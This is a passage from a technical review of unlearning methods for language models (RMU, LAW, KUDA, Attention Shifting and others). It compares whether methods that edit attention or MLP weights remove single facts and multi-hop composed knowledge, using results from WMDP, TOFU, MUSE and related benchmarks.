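M_new(t) and M_old(t) are the activations of one chosen layer at token t, in the model being trained and in a frozen copy of the original, respectively. L_f and L_r are the lengths, in tokens, of the hazardous and ordinary texts. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations in that direction. Training moves the activations on hazardous text towards large, meaningless values that later layers can't process well, while keeping the activations on ordinary text where they were.

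RMU changes far fewer weights. Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. They don't specify which weights within those layers they update, but Fang and colleagues say RMU updates only MLP weights. If so, the best-known method for removing hazardous knowledge already leaves the attention weights unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested RMU with WMDP, a set of four-option questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and on which guessing would score 25%. RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while its MMLU score fell by only one point. The results were similar for two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the unlearned models' activations,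 but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance.

Fang and colleagues later ran all three methods on Zephyr-7B, each with a retain term.

| Method | WMDP accuracy, biology and cybersecurity (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.9 | 33.0 |
| NPO | 38.9 | 45.7 |
| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 |

RMU's small loss on MMLU is concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous ones. Li and colleagues report that the model kept its college biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security. The retain set is part of the cause. They had collected harmless biology and cybersecurity texts for it, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because the more closely related texts tended to reteach the model the unwanted knowledge. The Wikipedia text doesn't distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology. When Fang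 and colleagues gave RMU a retain set of harmless texts close to the hazardous subjects, it still suppressed the WMDP answers, but the MMLU score fell further, to 51.9%.

### Methods that change only MLP layers

*Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), introduces a method called LAW that treats each MLP layer as a lookup table. The layer's first matrix turns its input into a key, k, and its second matrix, W, maps the key to a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To find the key for a fact, the researchers give the model the start of a sentence, such as "ChatGPT is developed by", and record the input to W at the last word. They then look for a change Δ to the matrix that solves

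maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ ε

K_w contains the keys of the unwanted facts, K contains the keys for what the layer stores in general, and ε is a small limit. The change should disturb the layer's output as much as possible for the unwanted facts and very little on average. Nobody can list everything in K, so the researchers estimate the statistics they need from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

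They tested LAW on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. From a collection of 332,036 Wikipedia facts, they selected the 40,182 that GPT-J could complete. After LAW, GPT-J could still complete 13.9% of them, and its average score on three general tests fell only from 65.6% to 63.9%. Gradient ascent on the same facts destroyed the model.

This success is partly due to LAW's starting point. The search begins from the solution of MEMIT, an editing method that the researchers used to make each fact lead to an end-of-text marker. In a test on GPT-2 XL with a smaller set of facts, LAW left 88% of the facts in place when it started from a random point, but only 0.1% when it started from MEMIT's solution with the same limit on the change. MEMIT alone left 4.6%, so LAW's new objective also contributes.

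LAW aims to remove knowledge while preserving reasoning. Wang and colleagues leave attention unchanged because they suppose it matters less than the MLPs for both, not because they want to protect reasoning. They also suppose that some keys in the MLPs are used for knowledge, some for reasoning, and some for both. By reasoning they mean tasks that don't depend on stored knowledge, such as answering questions about a supplied passage. That definition excludes combining two stored facts about Louis Joseph, so LAW could pass all their tests while leaving such chains intact or destroying chains it should have kept.

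KUDA, a three-step method from Fang and colleagues, leaves attention unchanged for a different reason. They argue that MLPs store knowledge while attention gathers meaning from the context, so this choice should protect the model's general abilities.

1. Causal tracing identifies the layers whose MLPs contribute most to factual answers. The researchers do this once per model, using about 1,000 general facts, and choose a block of neighbouring layers.
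2. A loss pushes the activations for forget-set text away from their original direction, measured at the last layer of the block. Training changes only the second MLP matrix in each chosen layer.
3. Before each update, the method strips out the parts that would affect retained text. If k is a key that retained text uses and ΔW is the change to the matrix, the aim is to have ΔW·k = 0, so that (W + ΔW)k = Wk and the layer's output stays the same. In practice the researchers relax this, because unwanted and retained text use many of the same directions.

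On Zephyr-7B, KUDA did about as well as RMU. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, KUDA did better, lowering WMDP accuracy from 56.5% to 27.1%, while RMU lowered it to 35.3%. KUDA also reduced MMLU accuracy less, from 73.0% to 68.9%, while RMU reduced it to 60.0%.

On the MUSE news articles, KUDA reduced the score for unwanted knowledge to 0.3. A model that had never trained on the articles scored 33.3, presumably because it could infer or guess some of the answers, so KUDA removed too much by the standard of retraining. A method that also blocks answers the model could have inferred may appear to have removed composed knowledge when it has actually made the whole topic unusable.

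### Why sparing attention matters

Suppose certain attention heads hold part of the relation "country of citizenship". LAW and KUDA leave the weights of those heads unchanged. The heads may still behave differently, because they read from a residual stream that the edited MLPs alter. But if a head receives an undamaged representation of Louis Joseph, it can extract "France" as before.

That could happen whenever a question depends on the fact in a way that the forget set did not cover. LAW records its key at the end of a prompt such as "Louis Joseph was a citizen of". A question about the continent of his citizenship ends in different words and produces different activations there, so the edited matrix may respond to it much as the original did. Wang and colleagues tested paraphrased questions, but a paraphrased question still has the same single fact as its answer.

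Leaving attention unedited is probably sensible when the target is one unwanted fact. The heads that find Louis Joseph's country would also find everyone else's, so changing them could damage the model's recall of those too. It becomes a problem when the developer wants to remove a composed capability but keep all the separate facts behind it. KUDA leaves attention alone because attention combines information, but combining these facts is what the developer wants to prevent. If attention does the combining, a method that edits only MLPs can interfere with what the heads read but cannot change how they combine it.

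If MLPs hold the relations instead of attention, as the relation-specific neurons in Llama 2 partly suggest, then restricting updates to MLP weights does little to weaken unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO can also change attention weights, so whether they leave the relational part of attention intact still needs testing.

### Methods that act on attention

Attention Shifting, the method of Tan and colleagues, changes how much each head attends to the words that carry a fact. It first estimates the importance of each word by masking it and measuring the effect on the model's certainty. Names and specific nouns tend to score high, and words such as "the" score low. It then sets a target for every head. If a is the weight that the head originally gives to a word, the target â is

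â = a(1 − λm) / Σ a′(1 − λm′)

where m is 1 for an important word and 0 for any other, λ is between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the suppression, and the sum runs over all the words the head can see, with a′ and m′ as their values. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "father" and 0.4 to unimportant words, then λ = 0.5 reduces the share for "father" to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. On retained text, the method slightly strengthens attention to important words instead.

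Attention Shifting freezes the model's original weights and trains only adapters, which are small sets of weights added inside the attention modules. The adapters have about 12 million parameters in total. Of these methods, Attention Shifting comes closest to an attention-only update.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on a Llama-2-7B model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors and on three sizes of GPT-Neo, an older open model. On TOFU, the overlap between the model's answers and the unwanted ones fell to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked where Evelyn Desmet was born, for example, the model replied "Nobody knows" after unlearning. Accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.76 on the other invented authors and fell from 0.83 to 0.80 on general knowledge. Gradient ascent with a retain term produced a similar overlap, 0.15, but its accuracy on general knowledge was 0.67.

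One of their examples comes close to separating an entity from a relation. After unlearning, the model no longer gave the birth details of Jaime Vasquez, an invented author, but it still described his literary workshops and gave another author's date of birth. A method that suppressed his name, or all birthdays, would have failed one of these checks. But this is only one example, and each question needs only one fact.

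Attention Shifting scored 0.17 on a measure of resemblance to a model retrained without the forget set, while the best alternative scored 0.89. Tan and colleagues argue that a refusal is better than the confident wrong answer a retrained model might give, and that argument is reasonable for privacy. They also acknowledge that the method suppresses behaviour and may leave traces of the knowledge in the model.

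Zare Zade and colleagues blur attention instead of redirecting it. An attention head normally computes

softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

Q and K contain the queries and keys that determine how well each pair of positions matches, V contains the information to be moved, and d is the length of a key. These attention keys are separate from the MLP keys that LAW uses. The softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Attention Smoothing divides the scores by a further number, the temperature τ:

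softmax( QKᵀ / (τ√d) ) V

A τ above 1 makes the attention weights more even. If a head attends to two words and one scores 3 points higher than the other, the higher-scoring word normally gets 95% of the attention. At τ = 2.3, a value the researchers used on TOFU, its share falls to 79%.

The researchers freeze the blurred model and use it only as a teacher. They train the original model to copy its predictions on the forget set, with a retain term for everything else. The trained model has ordinary attention, and the researchers don't describe restricting its training to attention weights. Some or all of the lasting change could therefore be in the MLPs, despite the method's name.

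The blurred teacher did provide a direct test of what attention contributes. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the words of TOFU answers into factual words and function words such as "is" and "the". As the temperature rose, the teacher became much worse at predicting factual words but only somewhat worse at function words. Blurring only three early layers (6 to 8) had a similar effect, and a teacher built that way worked nearly as well for unlearning.

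Recalling a fact therefore depends on precise attention, but this doesn't show whether an attention head stores the fact, since blurring would also disrupt a head that only delivers it. Function words are also easier to guess from grammar alone, so a model can predict them well even when its attention is blurred.

When used to remove knowledge of twenty authors on TOFU, the unlearning method Attention Smoothing preserved more of the model's other knowledge than NPO did, with a score of 73 to 74 compared with about 57. It also removed more of the targeted knowledge. On the MUSE news articles, it removed the wording far more thoroughly than the content. The score for reproducing the text word for word fell from 57.9 to below 9, lower than the 20.2 of a model never trained on the articles. The score for answering questions about them fell only from 64.4 to about 47, still above that model's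 32.8.

Tian and Zhou (2026) introduce ALMPU in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*. The method first freezes the model and attaches an adjustable multiplier to each dimension of every attention head's output. It trains the multipliers to make the model better at predicting hazardous text, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. It treats the heads with the largest multipliers as the most sensitive. In Zephyr-7B, these heads were concentrated in layers 5 to 9.

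ALMPU then alternates between two kinds of training. One updates the model's weights using RMU's loss. The other freezes the weights and trains small offsets to the outputs of the sensitive heads to restore the original predictions on hazardous text. The model thus has to unlearn the knowledge while the offsets simulate an attempt to restore it.

ALMPU was slightly less effective than RMU at lowering accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, leaving it at 29.9% compared with the 29.1% that Tian and Zhou obtained with RMU. However, the knowledge returns more slowly after fine-tuning with ALMPU. Applying offsets to a random quarter of the heads in one layer left accuracy at 30.8%, so choosing the sensitive heads made little difference to the initial removal. The selection step shows which heads help the model predict hazardous text when amplified, but not whether those heads store any hazardous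 knowledge.

### The missing comparison

None of these papers experimentally compares attention-only with MLP-only updates on composed knowledge. Most do not isolate the two components, because the part of the model a method refers to is often not the part it trains.

| Method | What the loss acts on | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Probability of unwanted text | All weights, by default |
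| RMU | Activations in one layer | Weights in three neighbouring layers |
| LAW | Outputs of MLP layers | Second MLP matrix in selected layers |
| KUDA | Activations in one layer | Second MLP matrix in selected layers |
| Attention Shifting | Attention weights | Adapters inside attention |
| Attention Smoothing | Predictions, copied from a model with blurred attention | No stated restriction |
| ALMPU | Activations in one layer and outputs of selected heads | Model weights, plus offsets to selected heads |

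Fang and colleagues applied KUDA to layers 15 to 18 of Zephyr-7B, where tracing had found attention dominant, and compared the result with that of applying it to layers where MLPs dominate. Removal worked best in layers 4 to 9, which are among the MLP-dominant layers. But KUDA changes only MLP matrices wherever it is applied, so the experiment compares MLP edits at two depths and does not provide the missing comparison between editing MLPs and editing attention.

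A component's depth may matter more than its type. The layers where KUDA worked best in Zephyr-7B overlap almost entirely with those where ALMPU found its sensitive heads in the same model, and Attention Smoothing could get most of its effect from layers 6 to 8. These early layers are roughly where Geva and colleagues found that models build their description of a subject. Disturbing that description by any method would make it harder to answer any question about the subject.

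Comparing scores across papers does not establish whether MLPs are the better target. On the MUSE news articles, KUDA, which targets MLPs, brought the score for unwanted knowledge close to zero, while Attention Smoothing left it near 47. But the two methods also differ in their losses and in how they protect retained knowledge. The same method can also give very different results in different papers. Gradient ascent with a retain term left a score of 27.3 for retained news knowledge in tests by Fang and colleagues, but 0.7 in tests by Zare Zade and colleagues.

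The tests mostly measure separate pieces of knowledge. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high WMDP score may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. A more important problem for unlearning is that a method could leave the ability to combine knowledge intact, and a test of separate pieces would not detect this.

The closest thing to a test of joining steps is a side result from Zare Zade and colleagues. After removing knowledge of some real people from models, they tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps. Attention Smoothing lowered MMLU scores by at most 1 point but maths scores by 7 to 12. One version of NPO lowered MMLU scores more than maths scores, by 10 points and 6. The larger drop in maths under Attention Smoothing is what we would expect if blurred attention weakens a model's ability to combine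 information. But a method that doesn't target attention, and instead trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted answers, also lowered maths scores by 6 points and MMLU scores by only about 1. The numbers in a maths problem are also in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how unlearning affects a model's ability to join facts it has stored.

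## When a removed fact can be worked out from the facts that remain

Even when a model fails every direct question about a fact that a developer has removed, someone can sometimes work the fact out from those that remain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still has the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, the lost fact is easy to recover.

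To test whether a removed fact can be worked out, some researchers list the facts an unlearned model retains and check whether they imply the missing one. Others ask the model a question that depends on the missing fact and see whether it answers. The two tests can give different results, because a model can retain every supporting fact and still fail to combine them.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the strictest definition. Let K be the set of triples that a model has before unlearning, and let R be a set of logical rules. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains everything in K plus everything that the rules can derive from it, however many steps that takes. If a method removes the facts in U while aiming at a target fact k, it has deeply unlearned k when

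k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

A fact is fully unlearned when nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial when the target fact itself is gone but can still be deduced.

Their example is an invented family. The target is that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. The model also has the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and one of the rules is

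(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

where ∧ means "and". The rule ignores stepchildren, which is acceptable in an invented family. Removing only the target achieves nothing against someone who knows the rule.

The removal has to spread further if there is a second route to the target. Suppose Wyatt also has a sister, Nora, whose mother is Camila. Another of the rules says that if someone's sister has a certain mother, that person is the mother's child too. The model then has five relevant facts:

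1. Camila's child is Wyatt (the target).
2. Camila's husband is Xavier.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Wyatt's sister is Nora.
5. Nora's mother is Camila.

The target, fact 1, follows from facts 2 and 3 together, and also from facts 4 and 5 together. Removing it successfully therefore means removing fact 1 itself, at least one of facts 2 and 3, and at least one of facts 4 and 5. Facts 1, 3 and 5 are one such set, and the set is minimal because restoring any of them makes the target available again. There are four minimal sets, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over another.

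With more rules, removed facts can themselves be worked out from the facts that remain. If the model also knows that Camila has a daughter called Nora, anyone can deduce fact 5 from that, so removing fact 5 doesn't help unless the daughter fact is removed too. In Wu and colleagues' dataset, deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten facts.

They score a method in two ways. Recall is the share of a minimal removal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set it came closest to completing:

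recall = max over U\* of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside the closest minimal set that the model kept. Suppose the model also has five biographical facts about the family, and a method removes facts 1 and 3 along with Wyatt's birth year. Recall is 2/3. The model keeps six of the seven facts outside that set, so accuracy is 0.86. The target can still be deduced through Nora. Any recall below 1 leaves the target deducible, because blocking every deduction requires removing a complete minimal set.

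The full dataset has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules. Wu and colleagues trained four models on it, the largest being Llama 3 8B, and tried to remove 55 family facts one at a time. They tested gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods, and none of the four reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts once recall had passed 0.8. Losing 23% of the other facts is a lot for removing one, especially as a recall of 0.8 is not enough to succeed.

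Gradient ascent could remove just the target fact with little damage to other facts. When it also had to remove the supporting facts, most of the damage was to closely related facts. The two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Some of this damage may have occurred because the researchers ran gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term.

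Deep unlearning is a stricter standard than matching a retrained model. A model retrained without the sentence about Camila's child would still learn the other four facts, so under the retraining standard, it isn't a failure if the target can be deduced from them. The stricter standard makes sense when the aim is to keep people from finding something out, rather than to erase the influence of a particular document. Wu and colleagues check which facts the model still has and apply the rules themselves. The model never has to combine facts, so a failure of deep unlearning isn't evidence about attention.

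### Supporting facts outside a family tree

Few real-world facts follow from others as strictly as family relationships do. Wei and colleagues therefore look for evidence that merely makes the removed fact likely. They build what they call a supporting subgraph in three steps:

1. They take candidate facts from YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph with over a million triples, looking for paths of up to three links between the subject and object of the removed fact.
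2. They ask the unlearned model whether each candidate is true, with the options Yes, No and Unknown. They keep the candidate if the model chooses Yes and is confident enough.
3. They give the facts that remain to OpenAI's o4-mini, which scores from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts support the removed one.

The confidence measure is the entropy of the model's answer:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each of the three options, corrected for overconfidence. H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when two options have half each. Wei and colleagues accept any H up to 1, so they count fairly weak beliefs as possible evidence.

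They removed 200 facts each from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using five methods. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in o4-mini's rating. In most settings, the score was at least 20% lower when o4-mini was given the supporting facts than when it was given only the model's confidence in the removed fact. For one version of NPO on Llama, the score fell from 0.690 to 0.585. Some of the larger percentage drops mean little. One method's score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, so the method had hardly unlearned anything to begin with.

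One of the removed facts was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, Llama's confidence in this fact was no longer high, but the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. o4-mini could infer the removed fact from these two. The inference is closer to an informed guess than a deduction, since an architect can be known for a client without having designed everything the client owns. Whether such a guess counts as a failure of unlearning depends on how much harm a correct guess could do.

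Wei and colleagues also had three PhD students rate 50 of the subgraphs, and the students' ratings correlated strongly with o4-mini's. Some disagreements arose because the students missed connections in subgraphs with 50 to 100 facts, and others because o4-mini overlooked an inference that took several steps.

### Removing the supporting facts too

If a model can work out the target fact from supporting facts, a developer can try to remove some of those as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DUMIC, a method for choosing which ones. DUMIC searches a model for paths of facts that support the target and discards those that don't imply it. It then solves a minimum-cut problem, which means finding the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining path. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it.

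Suppose we want a model to unlearn that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the Harry Potter books, are siblings. The model can infer this from their shared father, Arthur, or their shared mother, Molly. Say its confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's father, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's mother. To block both inferences, we have to remove one fact about each parent. The best choice is the pair with the lowest total confidence, which is the two facts about Ginny (0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3). An existing method such as NPO then unlearns these two facts along with the sibling fact.

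Wang and colleagues tested this on two open models released in 2026, using 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. The table gives their results for NPO. The first score measures how far unlearning broke the supporting paths. A path counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. The second score is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same. The third is accuracy on difficult reasoning tasks.

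| Model | Facts removed | Supporting paths broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
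| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and the minimum cut | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |

The perfect score on Gemma doesn't show successful unlearning, because the model had also lost all of its reasoning ability and related knowledge. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many of the paths for working out the removed fact usable. On Qwen, the minimum cut came close to full removal and did less damage to related knowledge.

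Removing only the targets broke most of the supporting paths in Qwen. Unlearning may have spread to neighbouring facts, or some of the 100 targets may have supported one another. Such overlap is likely because the researchers chose the facts with the most supporting paths as targets.

DUMIC also worked less well with more targets. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score for broken paths fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search found a smaller share of the paths for the added targets, and DUMIC can't cut a path it hasn't found. Asking the model what it knows doesn't find every path. When the researchers also looked for related names in the activations of Gemma's middle layers, the share of targets with at least one valid path rose from 76% to 93%.

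A minimum cut only helps if every path contains something the developer can do without. If every piece of a composed capability has legitimate uses, there may be no acceptable cut. The developer would then have to stop the model from combining the pieces, which DUMIC doesn't do.

### What happens to a chain when one link goes

Choi and colleagues ran the first unlearning test on chains of facts, using MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that join two to four real-world facts. In the main experiment, they removed 5% of the single facts (523) from Llama-3.1-8B and then asked it the questions that relied on those facts. Most of these questions relied on only one removed fact.

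The table shows probing accuracy after NPO with retain training, measured as the percentage of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first. The top row shows the original model's accuracy on the questions for the 5% experiment.

| Facts removed | Removed facts | Chains with a removed link | Retained facts | Chains with every link retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
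| 1% | 70.5 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| 5% | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| 10% | 67.3 | 79.6 | 90.5 | 84.1 |

Removing 5% of the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by about a third, but lowered accuracy on the chains that depended on them by only 8 points. The 8-point drop overstates the effect of losing a link, because accuracy also fell by 3 points on chains that had lost none.

Removing 10% of the facts lowered the score on affected chains to 79.6, but this doesn't show that the removal was more effective, because the score on intact chains fell slightly more, from 95.4 to 84.1. Choi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably losing knowledge in general. The retain training used only single-hop questions, so it didn't directly protect the model's ability to answer longer ones. General damage also affects chains more, because an error in any link can make the answer wrong.

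The probing score can detect an answer that the model favours but wouldn't write, but a high score doesn't mean that the model would give the answer. Before unlearning, Llama scored 98.1 on the chains, while the overlap between its written answers and the correct ones was only 29.2 out of 100. Differences in wording can explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. NPO without retain training damaged the model so badly that its written answers had no overlap with the correct ones, yet the model still had a probing score of 41.0 on the affected chains. A good part of the 90.0 could therefore come from how easy it is to rank the right answer first.

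The written answers show the same pattern, but more weakly. Overlap fell from 58.1 to 51.2 for the removed facts and only from 29.2 to 29.1 for the affected chains. The retain training made the model better at answering in the expected form, which raised its score on retained facts from 60.0 to 74.0, so the real loss on removed facts was probably larger than the measured 7 points.

In Phi-3.5-Mini, a smaller model, probing accuracy on the removed facts fell from 89.1 to 36.6, while accuracy on the affected chains rose from 81.4 to 88.5. Accuracy on intact chains rose by a similar amount, so the increase does not show that unlearning specifically strengthened the answers it was meant to weaken.

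One question asks for the continent of the country that the French rugby club Castres Olympique comes from. The original model answered "Europe" after wrongly placing the club in the United Kingdom, so its right answer did not prove that it knew the facts linking the club to the continent. After gradient ascent with retain training, the model correctly wrote that the country was France and the continent was Europe. One of these facts was in the forget set, but in this case unlearning had not removed it, so the model could still work out the answer.

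Choi and colleagues propose a filter that uses another model to split each question into single steps, then refuses to answer if the unlearned model's answer to any step appears uncertain. The filter cut probing accuracy from 90.0 to 7.4 on the affected chains and from 95.4 to 86.2 on the intact ones. But it doesn't change the weights, so it offers no protection once someone has downloaded the model.

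### Mixed results from newer benchmarks

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, March 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests each removed fact with direct, multi-hop and inverse questions. An inverse question reverses a single fact. If the direct question is "What is the capital of France?", the inverse is "Which country has Paris as its capital?" The researchers used only direct questions for unlearning.

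Their score is 1 minus the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so a higher score means more forgetting. After NPO, Llama 3 8B scored 0.635 on direct questions and 0.406 on multi-hop ones, which fits the pattern that Choi and colleagues found. Mistral-7B, which scored 0.992 and 0.998, does not fit it. However, Mistral was already poor at multi-hop questions before unlearning, with a score of 0.582, so it had less overlap to lose. For a fairer comparison, the table shows the share of its original overlap that each model lost.

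| Model and method | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 61% | 13% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 99% | 58% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 98% | −7% | 47% |

Even after this correction, NPO removed multi-hop knowledge from Mistral as completely as it removed single facts. The model's answers about unrelated facts didn't get worse, so a general collapse doesn't explain the result. Gradient ascent on the same model left about half of the multi-hop knowledge in place, so whether this knowledge survives evidently depends on the unlearning method.

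Inverse questions involve no chain, but answers to them survived unlearning better than answers to multi-hop questions in all three rows. For gradient ascent on Mistral, the answers to inverse questions improved slightly. This suggests a simpler explanation for much of the multi-hop gap. Unlearning works best on questions that resemble the ones used in training, and both multi-hop and inverse questions differ from those.

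Qian and colleagues tested a wider range of questions in August 2026. They used six structures from logic, each of which gives a different kind of indirect access to a fact. Their forgetting score, the relative loss of accuracy, is written here as a percentage. A negative score means that accuracy rose. These are the results for three methods on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Structure | Example | NPO | RMU | Attention Shifting |
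|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | What kind of animal is Hedwig? | 71.9 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Hypothetical syllogism (a chain) | On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | 60.6 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
| Modus ponens (a rule applied to a case) | As a Quidditch Seeker, what does Harry Potter have to catch? | 63.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
| Modus tollens (a rule applied in reverse) | All of Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic, and this person won't. What follows? | 26.8 | 10.6 | −43.9 |
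| Disjunctive syllogism (elimination) | The minister is either Fudge or Scrimgeour. If it isn't Scrimgeour, who is it? | 31.4 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Leibniz's law (another name for the same thing) | Which school house was the Boy Who Lived in? | 59.9 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Conjunctive composition (a shared property) | What do the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 44.3 | 87.9 | 72.5 |

NPO's results fit the idea that indirect questions are harder to unlearn, since it scored lower on every structure than on single facts. RMU's results contradict that idea, since it scored 22.0 on single facts but above 80 on elimination, aliases and shared properties. No structure is hard for every method. On modus tollens, for example, gradient ascent scored 88.6 and NPO scored 26.8.

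Ordinary chains are the fairest test of whether links between facts make them harder to unlearn. Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models, and chains were harder to unlearn than single facts in 10 of the 18 combinations and easier in the other 8.

The low scores on modus tollens may be weak evidence about stored knowledge. The example about Dumbledore's students supplies both the rule and the exception, so a model could conclude that the person isn't a student without knowing anything about the books. An unlearning method that preserves logical reasoning would then get a low forgetting score, even though a developer would want that reasoning preserved. The elimination example also reveals much of the answer because it leaves a single candidate. Testing a model trained without the forget set would show how many of these questions require the removed fact, but Qian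 and colleagues compare only the same model before and after unlearning.

Two of the methods give more direct evidence about attention. RMU reportedly changes only MLP weights, while Attention Shifting trains adapters inside the attention modules. If attention held the links, RMU should do worse on chains than on single facts, and Attention Shifting should have a better chance of removing the links, but the results were the opposite.

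| Model | RMU, single facts | RMU, chains | Attention Shifting, single facts | Attention Shifting, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 33.0 | 5.8 | −16.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.7 | 21.5 | 56.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.7 | 49.4 | 16.1 | 10.5 |

RMU did as well or better on chains in two models and almost as well in the third, while Attention Shifting did worse on chains in all three. This is weak evidence against the attention hypothesis, because the methods differ in their losses as well as in where they act. Attention Shifting also trains a model to attend less to important words rather than removing a relation from the attention weights.

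### Well-connected facts

A fact with many connections may be especially hard to remove, because a model has more ways to recover it. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that this depends on the unlearning method. They tried to remove two subjects, the Harry Potter books and the United States senators of 2000 to 2010, from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters.

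For each subject, they drew a graph that links people, places and events mentioned together in the source texts. They then scored every prompt x by the names in it:

score(x) = Σₙ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

Here freq(n) is the number of times the name n appears in the prompt, and hops(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest of a few central figures. A prompt that names a central figure and one of that figure's direct neighbours once each scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85.

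Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After Who's Harry Potter, a method that retrains the model to give generic continuations in place of the unwanted facts, the correlation weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, it was between −0.14 and −0.25 in all eight combinations of subject and model, which means better-connected facts were now less likely to survive.

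Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set. Gradient ascent would then damage those weights repeatedly, while the other method only covers the facts with new answers. This is plausible and compatible with the shared-parts explanation, which concerns overlap with knowledge the developer wants to keep. In this experiment the whole subject was unwanted, so most of a fact's neighbours were targets too.

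A correlation of −0.25 is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in whether a model answers correctly. The score also describes the prompt rather than the fact, and it rises whenever a prompt mentions more names.

The researchers tried to show causation by rewriting prompts to raise or lower their scores while asking for the same fact. After gradient ascent, raising the score of low-scoring prompts cut correct answers from 13% to 4%, and lowering the score of high-scoring prompts increased them from 37% to 62%. Both changes match the negative correlation, but before any rewriting the model did better on the high-scoring prompts, which doesn't match it. Adding a name to a prompt can also give the model a useful hint, or make the prompt look more like the text it was trained to suppress, without changing how the fact is connected inside the model.

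### Joining facts in writing

These studies differ in whether the unlearned model has to combine the facts itself. Wu and colleagues combine them with fixed rules, Wei and colleagues use o4-mini, and Wang and colleagues have a separate model check which paths support the target. These three tests show what a person could work out with the unlearned model's help, whether or not the model could do it alone. Only the multi-hop questions of Choi, Dahal, Qian and their colleagues require the unlearned model to combine the facts.

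Even then, the model may work out the removed fact in writing, where each step becomes an ordinary single-hop question. It reached the answer about Castres Olympique this way. Such an answer is not evidence that relations are stored in attention, because the model needs only two surviving single facts and the ability to follow a text to produce it.

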